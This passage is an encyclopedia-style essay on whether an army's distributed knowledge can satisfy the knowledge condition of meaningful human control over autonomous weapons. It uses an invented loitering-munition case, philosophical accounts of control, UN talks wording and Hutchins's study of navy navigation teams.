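# Distributed cognition and organizational knowledge as a basis for human control of weapons

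## An attack whose relevant facts are spread among many people

Human control of weapons is the principle that people should decide when, and against whom, armed forces use force. In the debate over weapons that choose their own targets, it is usually called meaningful human control, which requires that humans, not software alone, remain in control of the use of force and responsible for it. Most versions require that somebody know what the weapon will do and what it is likely to hit. This part of the requirement, the knowledge condition, specifies who must know what for control to exist.

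The knowledge condition is hard to apply to armies because their knowledge is divided among many people. Intelligence analysts know the area, engineers know the software, testers know how the weapon fails, and the commander who approves an attack may know little of any of it. One response is to apply the condition to the organization instead of to a single person. Researchers on distributed cognition hold that people and instruments can carry out one computation together, as in the navy navigation team that Edwin Hutchins studied. Some philosophers also hold that a group can know something that none of its members knows. If these views are right, an army might meet the knowledge condition even when no individual member does.

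### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting aids

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* and the Pentagon define it in almost the same way. In September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed to describe it as a combination of weapons and other components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

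A weapon still counts as autonomous if its planners name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack, the group's chair said in remarks that the United Nations published as an automatic transcript. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that the planners have picked out themselves. Weapons that work from a class have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* classes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

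AI targeting aids, which officials call AI decision-support systems, give advice and leave the attack to people. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* gives examples: an aid may propose targets, estimate the civilian harm an attack would cause, or suggest a course of action. Leaving the attack to people matters less for the knowledge condition than one might expect, because a person who approves a proposed target still depends on what analysts put into the aid and on what testers found out about its errors. The political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human placed at the end of such a process can look reassuring but have no real effect on the decision.

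### What the proposals ask people to know

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaigning organization. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, lists the report's three elements as information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. The information element is an early and demanding statement of a knowledge condition. It requires the operator "and others responsible for attack planning" to have adequate information on the target area, why a given object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. Trabucco objects that this element adds nothing because the law of armed conflict already requires the same information. Even if she is right, the operator and planners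 still need that information.

Governments have not settled on the phrase. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has said it left the term vague on purpose because the right level changes with the setting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that draft, states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects of autonomous weapons.

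Those words allow two readings. One is that each responsible person, or at least one of them, must be able to anticipate the effects. The other is that it is enough if the responsible people could do so between them. The drafters did not choose between these readings and may not have noticed the ambiguity. The group's final report replaced the draft in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks, so the draft's wording is best read as evidence of what delegates had in mind. The experts still have time to be more exact. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's member states failed in November to agree on treaty negotiations but gave the experts two more years, 2027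 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The states will decide its legal force afterwards.

### Who does what before and during an engagement

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets, from selection to effect. It may last only seconds, though the work that makes it possible takes years. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) compare AI systems with aircraft, where the system includes the designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots because the aircraft cannot operate without them.

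Engineers first choose the type of model and write the software that limits the weapon's behavior. If the model learns from examples, people also have to label them. Testers then run the weapon against sample targets and count its errors. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires that a weapon show appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions. A tester can know a weapon's failures in detail without ever learning where it will be used.

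Analysts study which enemy units are in a place and which roads civilians use there and at what hours, but they may know nothing about the weapon.

The commander decides whether to use this weapon in this place. Trabucco's Modern War Institute article treats that as the most critical decision in planning an operation, because a city holds far more civilians than a desert or an open sea. The commander also sets limits, and the December draft mentions limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out alone.

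The operator launches the weapon and, if the radio link holds, watches it. What the operator learns depends heavily on the screen. In Trabucco's example, a display reports a 95 percent probability that a target is an enemy, and the same person might respond differently if it stressed the 5 percent probability that the target is not.

By the time an autonomous weapon selects a target, the engineers and testers will have finished their work months earlier, and the analyst may have gone off shift. Unless the operator can still call off the attack, human knowledge can affect the result only if someone has already built it into the software, the limits or the decision to launch. Networks of sensors and weapons make this problem worse. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in such a network the sensor that finds a target,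 the component that validates it and the weapon that strikes it may all change with circumstances. Nobody could then list in advance the people whose knowledge a given engagement will depend on.

### An invented example: the grain trucks

The following case is invented and simpler than any real attack. An army sends a loitering munition to destroy radar vehicles in a fixed area crossed by a road. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Unlike the Harpy, which looks for radar signals, this one uses a camera and a classifier, software that labels what the camera picks up as "radar vehicle" or "anything else". The relevant facts are spread among four people.

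| Person | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 25 grain trucks use the road today | How often the classifier errs, or that it is dusty |
| Tester | The classifier took trucks for radars in 6 of 50 dust trials (12%), and in at most about 1% of trials in clear weather | Where and when the army will use the weapon |
| Operator | It is dusty | That dust matters, or how many trucks to expect |
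| Commander | The army has certified the weapon | Any of the facts above |

The sum is short. Suppose that each truck passes once through the camera's view and that today's dust is like the dust in the trials. The expected number of false identifications is the number of trucks times the error rate:

- in clear weather, 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 at most;
- in dust, 25 × 0.12 = 3.

So the army should expect about 3 false identifications instead of 0.25, and nobody in it knows this. Fifty trials is a small sample, so the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around 6 in 50 runs from about 6 to 24 percent, which puts the expected number between about 1.4 and 6. Even the low end is more than five times the clear-weather figure.

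The figure of 3 is the expected number of errors if the classifier looked at all 25 trucks. A single munition cannot hit three trucks, because it destroys itself on the first thing it attacks, so the chance that it attacks any truck is more useful here. If no real radar turns up first and the errors are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.88²⁵, or about 96 percent, compared with roughly 22 percent at the 1 percent error rate. The errors are probably not independent, because dust thick enough to cause one will tend to cause the next, so 96 percent is probably too high. The expected number of errors is 3 whether or not they are independent.

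A commander would want to know even the 22 percent figure before launching, and this commander has heard neither figure. The certificate does not help because it covers the weapon in general, while today's danger comes from an error rate multiplied by the traffic on one road. The commander could easily reduce that danger by waiting for the dust to settle or the trucks to pass, or by sending a weapon that somebody steers.

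### The question, and why it is separate from blame

Can the organization's knowledge meet the knowledge condition when no person's knowledge does?

The army should have told the commander about the dust trials, but that advice assumes that a person has to know, which is the point in dispute. If facts scattered through an army were enough, this army would have met the condition that morning without anyone sharing what they knew. Hardly anybody would accept that, so a defender of organizational knowledge has to say what else an army needs. An opponent has to explain why a single human should matter so much when every other part of the attack is a joint effort. The tracing condition of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, for example, requires that an outcome lead back to at least one human with suitable understanding, which seems to exclude the army's knowledge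 from the start.

One can also grant that the army knows about the three trucks and still deny that it has control. If an organization cannot use a fact to influence a launch, knowing that fact gives it no more control over the launch.

Writers on technology use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a system that no one of them is clearly responsible for its failures. Trabucco observes that people usually raise the problem to assign responsibility, and argues that it also bears on control. In Trabucco's imagined case, a drone fires while its operator is still deliberating and kills six noncombatants. The public argues about the operator and overlooks the developers and the planner who let the drone strike on its own in remote areas.

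Whether an attack was under control is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it. Perhaps nobody in the grain-truck case did anything wrong. The tester filed an accurate report, nobody asked the analyst about trucks, and the operator launched a certified weapon on a lawful order. The attack was still out of control, in the sense that no one was in a position to see what it would probably do. A commander who had all the numbers and launched anyway would have been in control and to blame. Assigning responsibility therefore does not ensure control. Under the December draft, states and individuals are responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons. A government might well pay for the trucks under such a rule, but its payment would not show that anyone had known they were in danger.

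### Information, knowledge and understanding

People say loosely that an army "knew" something when they mean that it had a document. An army has information on file when there is a record that someone could consult to learn it. The report on the dust trials is on a server, and would be there even if the tester had retired and nobody else had ever opened it.

Knowing a fact takes more than storing it. On the ordinary view, which is enough here, a person knows something when it is true and they believe it on good grounds. The tester knows the 12 percent figure and can use it without looking it up, so a tester who happened to hear about the dust and the trucks would object at once, which a file cannot do.

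Understanding the fact means grasping why it holds. Suppose an engineer has worked out that the classifier distinguishes trucks from radar vehicles mainly by the gap between the cab and the load, and that dust blurs the gap. The engineer can now answer questions that no trial has covered. Smoke and snow will probably cause the same errors, and trucks with a wide gap may be classified correctly even in dust. The tester, who knows the error rate but not the cause, can only say that nobody has tried those conditions.

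The proposals for human control do not distinguish between having information and understanding it. Article 36 asked for information. The December draft refers to effects that people can "anticipate" and limitations that are "understood", and it offers realistic testing and training for commanders and operators as the means of understanding those limitations. Training passes on some of the information that testing produces, but a commander could complete it and remember a list of approved conditions without knowing why dust is not on the list.

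The expectation of three false identifications fails every one of these tests. The error rate is on file, the analyst knows the number of trucks, and the operator can see the dust, but no document contains the figure 3, nobody believes it, and nobody could explain it. Anyone who says the army knows to expect three false identifications must therefore mean more than that the army keeps good records.

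## What someone in control of a weapon must know

Nobody in the grain-truck army expected three false identifications, so the army seems to fail any knowledge condition, but whether it does depends on the condition's wording. The main proponents of such a condition disagree about how much one person has to know.

### Informed use

Accounts of human control agree that a person can fire a weapon without controlling it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon each time. The paper attributes the lack of control to a lack of information, because the person knows nothing about the target or what the shot will do.

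It is harder to say how much information is enough. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range gets all the information from sensors and computers, yet they still consider that pilot in control. If armies have hardly ever met a standard, it does little to show what autonomous weapons change.

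Their own standard is that a person needs enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make an informed decision about whether their own action is lawful. They say that not everyone in the chain needs the complete picture. A pilot may bomb a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders chose beforehand. The pilot is then responsible for the bombing, and the others are responsible for choosing the target. Relying on others "does not mean blind trust", they write, but they do not say what the pilot should check.

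Horowitz and Scharre say people must have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful "given what they know" about the target, the weapon and the context. Read literally, this standard is easier to meet the less a person knows. The commander in the truck case knows only that the army has certified the weapon, which gives the commander no reason not to launch. Horowitz and Scharre would probably still object, because they also want training to give operators a clear understanding of the weapon's limits in particular environments. The operator who can see the dust but does not know that it matters has missed that training. The army could fix this with one line in a manual, but that would not require anyone to be told how many trucks were on the road.

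*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, sets a higher standard. They treat a technology as a tool that turns a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting, so the user should understand the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. They accept that other people will maintain the weapon and gather the information. But primary accountability may lie with whoever most directly ties these pieces together, and that person must act while the information is still relevant.

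Roff and Moyes also argue that a human must judge each attack separately, at the tactical level, and that orders from higher up cannot replace this judgment. They infer this from the law of armed conflict, which places its duties of precaution, including the duty to verify targets, on those who plan or decide on an attack. They worry that defining an attack too broadly would weaken this requirement. The larger the area and the longer the weapon runs, the less a commander can predict, so a government that called a month of strikes across a province "one attack" would leave its commander with hardly any useful information about it.

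The grain-truck attack fails this standard. The commander combines the pieces and presumably understands the aim, but understands neither the weapon's weakness nor the conditions on the road.

### Tracking: would the weapon have acted differently?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its account of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, even if the action has ordinary physical causes. Guidance control has two parts.

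The process that produces the action must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, a person acting through it would recognize a strong reason to do otherwise and change the action. An agoraphobic person lacks this responsiveness if they see someone on the street who needs help and agree that there is every reason to go out, but cannot. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that the person has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot later blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons belong to the brainwashers.

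Fischer and Ravizza mainly had a single mind in view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the weapon, its software and the people around it, and they rebuild the part about reasons with the help of Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick held that a person S knows a proposition P when four things are true:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
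4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The fourth line covers slightly different circumstances in which P is still true, since otherwise it would add nothing to the first two. The third line excludes luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a viewer who leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. Rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost, so it is not knowledge. Nozick calls the missing connection tracking. A belief tracks a fact when it would change if the fact changed, as a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature of a room.

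In the military version, P is "children are present at the target", and M is the method a soldier uses to find out, such as a drone's camera and its software. M would register children if, and only if, they were present. M may be probabilistic, in which case somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for its reliability.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon both to find the children and to respond to what the humans behind it have reason to do. If the figures turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the soldiers could in principle lawfully attack, the human reasons are different, and the system must be able to behave differently too.

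A method can give right answers for a long time without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and seemed never to fail. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. The classifier in the truck case has the same kind of defect, because it relies on the gap between cab and load, which is a good sign of a truck until dust blurs it.

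Like the munition, the army fails at tracking. It would have launched at the same hour and in the same way if the road had been empty, or if the tester had found no errors in dust. The facts about the road and the test are in the organization, but they don't affect what it does. One can establish this failure without deciding whether the army "knew" anything.

The reasons that a weapon tracks need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons, which can come from designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. The reasons need not be good, either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack gets the behavior they wanted, so the weapon is under control and the commander is guilty. Suppose an engineer had programmed the launcher to refuse to fire whenever dust cut visibility. The weapon would be responding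 to the engineer's reason for caution, even though the engineer was asleep at the time and the commander had never heard of the dust trials. Tracking can therefore hold even if nobody at the launch knows the relevant facts.

### Tracing: at least one human who understands

Their other condition does require a person. It draws on Fischer and Ravizza's demand that the process be the agent's own, and on the familiar idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for the crash because he decided to drink before driving.

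When a complex machine fails, someone other than its operator may be responsible. For example, airline pilots normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let them do what duty requires, or have others inspect it. If the pilot did everything one could expect and the system still failed, an engineer or inspector may be responsible.

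The tracing condition requires that at least one of the people who design, program, operate and deploy the weapon "understands or is in the position to understand" what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

At least one person must both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who are vividly aware of a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends any misuse, and the group as a whole has everything the condition mentions. The weapon may still be outside meaningful human control, because no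 individual has both kinds of understanding.

They argue that tracing serves mainly to guarantee that some individual is "capable and motivated to take active steps" against a bad outcome, rather than to find someone to blame afterwards. In their example, the programmers have no motive to intervene and the commanders do not know that they should.

It is hard to say whether the grain-truck attack fails this condition. The tester knew that the classifier mistakes trucks for radars in dust, and so understood the weapon's capabilities and one possible effect of using it. If the tester also expected to answer for that effect, the tester seems to satisfy the condition as worded. But the tester did not know where or when the army would launch, and could not have acted to prevent this attack. The condition's purpose looks like a better guide here than its wording, because Santoni de Sio and van den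 Hoven did not intend a safeguard that a tester could satisfy months earlier and that would then have no bearing on the launch.

The phrase "in the position to understand" is also a problem, because almost any commander with a telephone could meet that condition if being able to ask is enough. The commander could have had the answer in ten minutes by calling the tester, the analyst and the operator, but would have had no reason to call without some hint that dust mattered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more than this. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, of things a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, ranging from the possible presence of civilians to whether an enemy could take over the software. They doubt that commanders will manage all this in practice just because official procedures tell them to.

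### Three readings of the condition

One can read the knowledge condition in three ways, and it helps to give each a name.

On the single-knower reading, one person must know everything relevant to the attack. The Robot Arms Control committee's standard is the clearest example, and Roff and Moyes come close to it. The tracing condition also requires an individual knower, but that person must understand what the weapon can do, not know every relevant fact about a particular attack. On the single-knower reading, the grain-truck attack was out of control, and the remedy is for one person to hear three facts and multiply two numbers. This is easy for a single munition but may be impossible for a commander with hundreds in the air. In that case Horowitz and Scharre's objection applies, because much ordinary warfare would fail the standard along with autonomous warfare.

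On the own-part reading, each person must know what their own task requires. Horowitz and Scharre's bomber pilot fits this reading. A three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, summarized in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, develops it more fully. The series treats human control as a chain of judgments over the whole life of a weapon, from the developers' choice of training data to the commander's limits on a mission and the operator's chance to stop an attack. Operators in some ways have the least control of anyone in the chain, and the series rates their contribution lower than public debate does, since they tire, come to trust the machine too much and may have to act faster than people can.

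No one in this scheme has to know everything. Commanders do not need to write code, just as nobody expects them to master the physics of bullets, and specialists can supply the knowledge they lack. It is a separate question whether a commander who is told something by a specialist then knows it. Under the requirements in the summary, however, a commander must thoroughly understand the risks of the particular system, including how it may fail under specific conditions.

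The truck case depends on what counts as a person's "part". If it is just the job the army assigned, then everyone knew their own part: the analyst counted the trucks, the tester measured the errors, the operator saw the weather and the commander checked the certificate. The attack was still out of control. The series avoids this result only because it gives the commander a larger part, which includes knowing that the weapon fails in dust. But a commander who knew about the dust trials would still need the number of trucks from the analyst and the weather from the operator. So the own-part reading works only if somebody's part is to combine what the others know.

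This brings it closer to the single-knower reading than its supporters may like, but the two still differ because the person who puts the parts together can work with conclusions. A commander who hears "do not launch in dust while civilian trucks are on that road" knows enough to hold fire without knowing the figure of 12 percent or the reason for it. The scheme also omits intelligence analysts, since its three kinds of actor are developers, commanders and operators, yet in this case the analyst has the only fact about civilians.

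On the organizational reading, it is enough for the army to know, regardless of which people in it know. None of these authors defends this outright. Tracking comes closest, because it applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines and lets the reasons come from anyone along the chain. What the reading implies for the trucks depends on what an army needs, beyond scattered facts, to know something. If knowing requires that the facts be able to change what the army does, this army did not know. An army would meet that requirement if its planning software combined the error rate, the traffic and the weather and then blocked the launch, even if no human ever saw the result. A supporter of tracing would then ask whether anyone understood the software well enough to answer for it.

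### The wording in the UN talks and in US policy

None of the official texts chooses among these readings, but each fits some of them better than others.

The UN wording changed during 2026. In April the chair's report still used the December draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). By the final session in late summer, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In the same transcript, Turkey's delegate, speaking hours before the group adopted its report on September 4, also uses the new phrase and says that it creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require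 constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Turkey's interpretation answers a question the chair raised in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether people can exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, the people whose knowledge matters may have finished their work before the launch. This fits the own-part reading, as does Greece's remark that humans should exercise control through a chain of command.

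Another delegation's argument shows how easily the number of people involved can be overlooked. In a further United Nations transcript, it maintained that once the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" have determined a specific target, "the human" has already made the critical judgment. The delegation began with a group of people and ended with one human, so a supporter of any of the three readings could accept its statement.

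The parts of the July draft that bear most directly on knowledge do not specify who must have it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes one paragraph that would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and another that would require the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The description does not name who must anticipate the effects, so an organization could claim to have done it. Predictability is a property of the weapon, and a weapon can have it without anyone making the prediction. The classifier's errors in dust were predictable to within a sampling error because the tester had measured them, but nobody predicted what would happen on that road.

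The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule from earlier drafts that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Such a rule would reduce how much anyone has to know. As an example of an object the rule would exclude, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and has since gone back to carrying civilians. Striking the bus lawfully would require up-to-date knowledge of how people are using it. The rule would not have protected the grain trucks, because the army was looking for radars, which are military by nature, and the classifier mistook the trucks for radars.

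The United States objects to the word "control", and in March 2026 its delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. This is in line with the Pentagon's deliberately flexible standard, under which the appropriate level of judgment can vary even between functions of a single weapon. Different people can presumably supply the judgment for different functions, so the own-part reading fits best. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy supports the standard with requirements that Horowitz and Scharre list, including time limits on the weapon's operation, screens that trained operators can understand, and suitable training.

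"Good faith" still requires little knowledge, because an honest person can be badly informed. The commander in the truck case launched a certified weapon without knowing that anything was wrong. If that commander fell short of the American wording at all, it was on "care", since a careful commander might have asked which conditions the certificate did not cover.

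## How a navy navigation team finds its ship's position

If an army can know something that none of its members knows, smaller organizations should be able to as well. The best-known possible example is the team of sailors who work out a large ship's position near land. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied such teams at sea and described which sailor handles which information. His account is detailed enough for readers to check whether anyone aboard knows the position or only the team does.

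### Hutchins's fieldwork

Hutchins came to study navigation teams by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study what its steam engine operators knew. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the navigation bridge, partly for fresh air. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls writing down all 61 engine and helm commands in the last 75 minutes before the crew shut the engines down, but the navigation team interested him more.

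The study itself began in 1984, when Hutchins was a civilian psychologist at a Navy research center in San Diego. He knew navigation from racing yachts, and he meant to study how individuals think outside the laboratory. He realized only after his first study period at sea how much of the thinking the sailors divided among themselves. The book follows a helicopter transport ship under the invented name USS Palau. Hutchins also changed the sailors' names, but he took their words from audio recordings. According to Hutchins (2016), the psychologist Colleen Seifert, who worked with him on the data, made further observations aboard the USS Denver.

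Hutchins treats the sailors, their instruments and their charts as one computing system. *Distributed Cognition* (2000), which he wrote with James Hollan and David Kirsh, applies the same approach to airline cockpits. A flight crew remembers things using the pilots' own memories, what they tell each other and the objects they handle, so a theory of one pilot's memory cannot explain how the crew remembers.

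### One fix, step by step

A fix is a position that a navigator works out from observations. For most of a voyage, one sailor does this alone. Near a harbor, where the ship has little room to maneuver, the work can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* describes a team of up to ten people in four connected places: the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting position on each side of the ship.

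The method uses lines. A sailor who sees a lighthouse due east must be somewhere on the line that runs due west from it. Navigators call this a line of position, and the ship is where such lines cross. The team usually repeats the following cycle every three minutes, according to Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book:

1. A member of the team announces the moment over the intercom.
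2. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already identified. Each looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale connected to the ship's gyrocompass, and reads the landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
3. The bearing takers report these three-digit numbers over the intercom. They speak directly to the recorder, so the team needs no separate phone talker to relay the numbers.
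4. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
5. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, and draws a line on the chart. The three lines form a small triangle that marks the ship's position.
6. Another sailor measures the depth of the water. The team periodically compares the sightings with other readings, including radar.
7. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work, interpret the chart and the log, and give steering orders.

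Seifert and Hutchins (1989) explain in *Learning from Error* that the fix supports the decisions of the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements. Officers vary in how closely they look at the chart. In the forum thread *Description of Navigating by Eye*, a former Coast Guard quartermaster, an enlisted navigation specialist, recalls that the officer with the conn stayed forward and that officers did not normally go to the chart table. But when the harbor team was on duty, the ship's navigator, also an officer, took over the plot.

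During each cycle the same information changes form several times. A direction in the world becomes a number on a scale, then spoken digits, then writing in a log, then an angle on a protractor and finally a pencil line. Hutchins is referring to these changes when he says that the team computes. A bearing taker has to find the right landmark, read the scale and speak at the right time, but does not need to know how to plot a fix.

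The team also uses shortcuts that leave almost no arithmetic to do. *The technology of team navigation*, AcaWiki's summary of a chapter Hutchins published in 1990, describes one for finding the ship's speed. The plotter measures how many yards the ship has traveled in three minutes and divides by 100 to get the speed in knots. This works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so each knot of speed adds about 100 yards. At 10 knots the ship covers roughly 1,000 yards in the three minutes between fixes, which is a long way in a harbor if the last fix was wrong.

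### Why the team draws three lines when two would do

Two lines of position are enough to locate a ship, but they also cross when one of the bearings is wrong, and the crossing doesn't show the error. A third line passes through the same point if all the bearings are right. In practice, slight inaccuracies leave a small triangle between the three lines, and a bad bearing makes it larger.

The plotter draws each line from the landmark's place on the chart, so a wrong bearing swings the line around that landmark like the hand of a clock. If the landmark is a distance d away and the bearing is wrong by an angle e, the line misses the ship by d × sin e. At 4,000 yards:

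- a 1-degree error moves the line by 4,000 × sin 1°, or about 70 yards;
- a 10-degree misreading moves it by 4,000 × sin 10°, or about 695 yards.

Misreading a single digit, such as 067 for 057, can put a bearing off by 10 degrees. Suppose that the other two bearings are exact and that the three correct lines would cross at 60 degrees to one another. A 1-degree error in the third bearing then produces a triangle with sides of about 80 yards. A 10-degree error produces one with sides of about 740 to 910 yards, nearly the distance the ship covers between fixes at 10 knots, and the plotter would certainly notice it. If the team had used only the bad line and one good one, the two lines would have crossed 740 yards or more from the ship's true position, and nothing on the chart would have revealed the error.

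The triangle does not show which bearing is wrong, so somebody has to take the bearings again or compare the fix with other evidence. An error that all three bearings share may not produce a triangle at all. If the gyrocompass is off by 5 degrees, all the lines swing by the same amount and the angles between them stay correct. If the ship is also on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, the lines still meet at a single point, but at the wrong place on that circle. If the circle has a radius of 2,000 yards, the fix is off by 2 × 2,000 × sin 5°, or about 350 yards.

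To catch such an error, the team needs a check that does not depend on the compass, such as the depth of the water or a distance measured by radar. A commenter in the forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* says that Hutchins's 1990 chapter matches what they saw on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987, and adds that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time. That team worked in the combat information center, the room where a warship's crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft.

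### Frequent errors, nearly all of them caught

Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships and took notes, and on some ships they also recorded audio and video. Every team did its job satisfactorily. The sailors made errors at rates that Seifert and Hutchins call surprisingly high, but they caught and corrected virtually all of them before the result left the team, so the finished fixes did not show how many errors there had been.

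The paper gives no counts, so "virtually all" is the observers' judgment. The researchers could not have recorded errors that neither they nor the sailors noticed, so the true share of errors caught may be lower. Still, a badly wrong fix is hard to overlook for long when the ship is close to land and the team takes another fix three minutes later.

Seifert and Hutchins name four things that detecting an error requires:

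- **Access.** Somebody must be able to see or hear the mistake, or some sign of it.
- **Knowledge or expectation.** That person must know how the task works, or roughly what the result should be.
- **Attention.** They must actually be checking the work against that expectation.
- **Perspective.** People who use the same information for different purposes notice different mistakes.

The plotter catches so many of the bearing takers' errors because the plotter sees the bearings differently. To a bearing taker, a bearing may be only three digits on a scale, and 067 looks as reasonable as 057. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and draw it on the chart, where a wrong bearing produces a line through the wrong part of the harbor.

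The knowledge comes from the way sailors advance. Beginners take bearings, which is one of the simplest jobs, and with experience they move on to jobs that process the data. They therefore move through the jobs in the same order as the information does. Anyone who can see a bad number has usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins say that such teams could exist without this overlap in knowledge, and that nobody seems to have planned it.

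In one example, a novice navigator gave a wrong answer that an officer might easily have believed. At noon the ship was directly west of the harbor, and someone asked the novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked that distance from the harbor entrance. An experienced quartermaster, looking on, saw that the novice had answered an easier question, about how far a ship can go in four hours, and objected that a ship that went as far as the mark would not be back in time. If the ship was one hour out at noon, it would have reached the mark at 1500 and the harbor at 1900. The right method is to subtract the hour already needed for the return from the four available and halve the rest, so the ship could go west for another hour and a half.

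Some ships assign an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others work and checks for errors but takes no part in the computation. Among other things, the evaluator checks whether the result fits the world outside the ship, which people busy with numbers may forget to do. This leaves the team with one fewer skilled person to do the work, and the evaluator may find an error later than someone doing the work would have.

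Sharing more knowledge within the team is not always better. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that bearing takers would catch more of their own mistakes if their sights showed the full circle of directions instead of a small part of the scale, because they could then see each number as a direction. But a bearing taker who knows what the reading should be may also see the expected number instead of the real one. Hutchins also concluded from simulations of groups of simple neural networks that more communication does not always help a group.

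When someone catches an error in time, the sailor who made it and the others within earshot learn from it. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a reading guide for a course that used the book, has students explain why a team might prefer some errors to none. That preference makes sense only if the team catches the errors before passing them on.

### The day the gyrocompass failed

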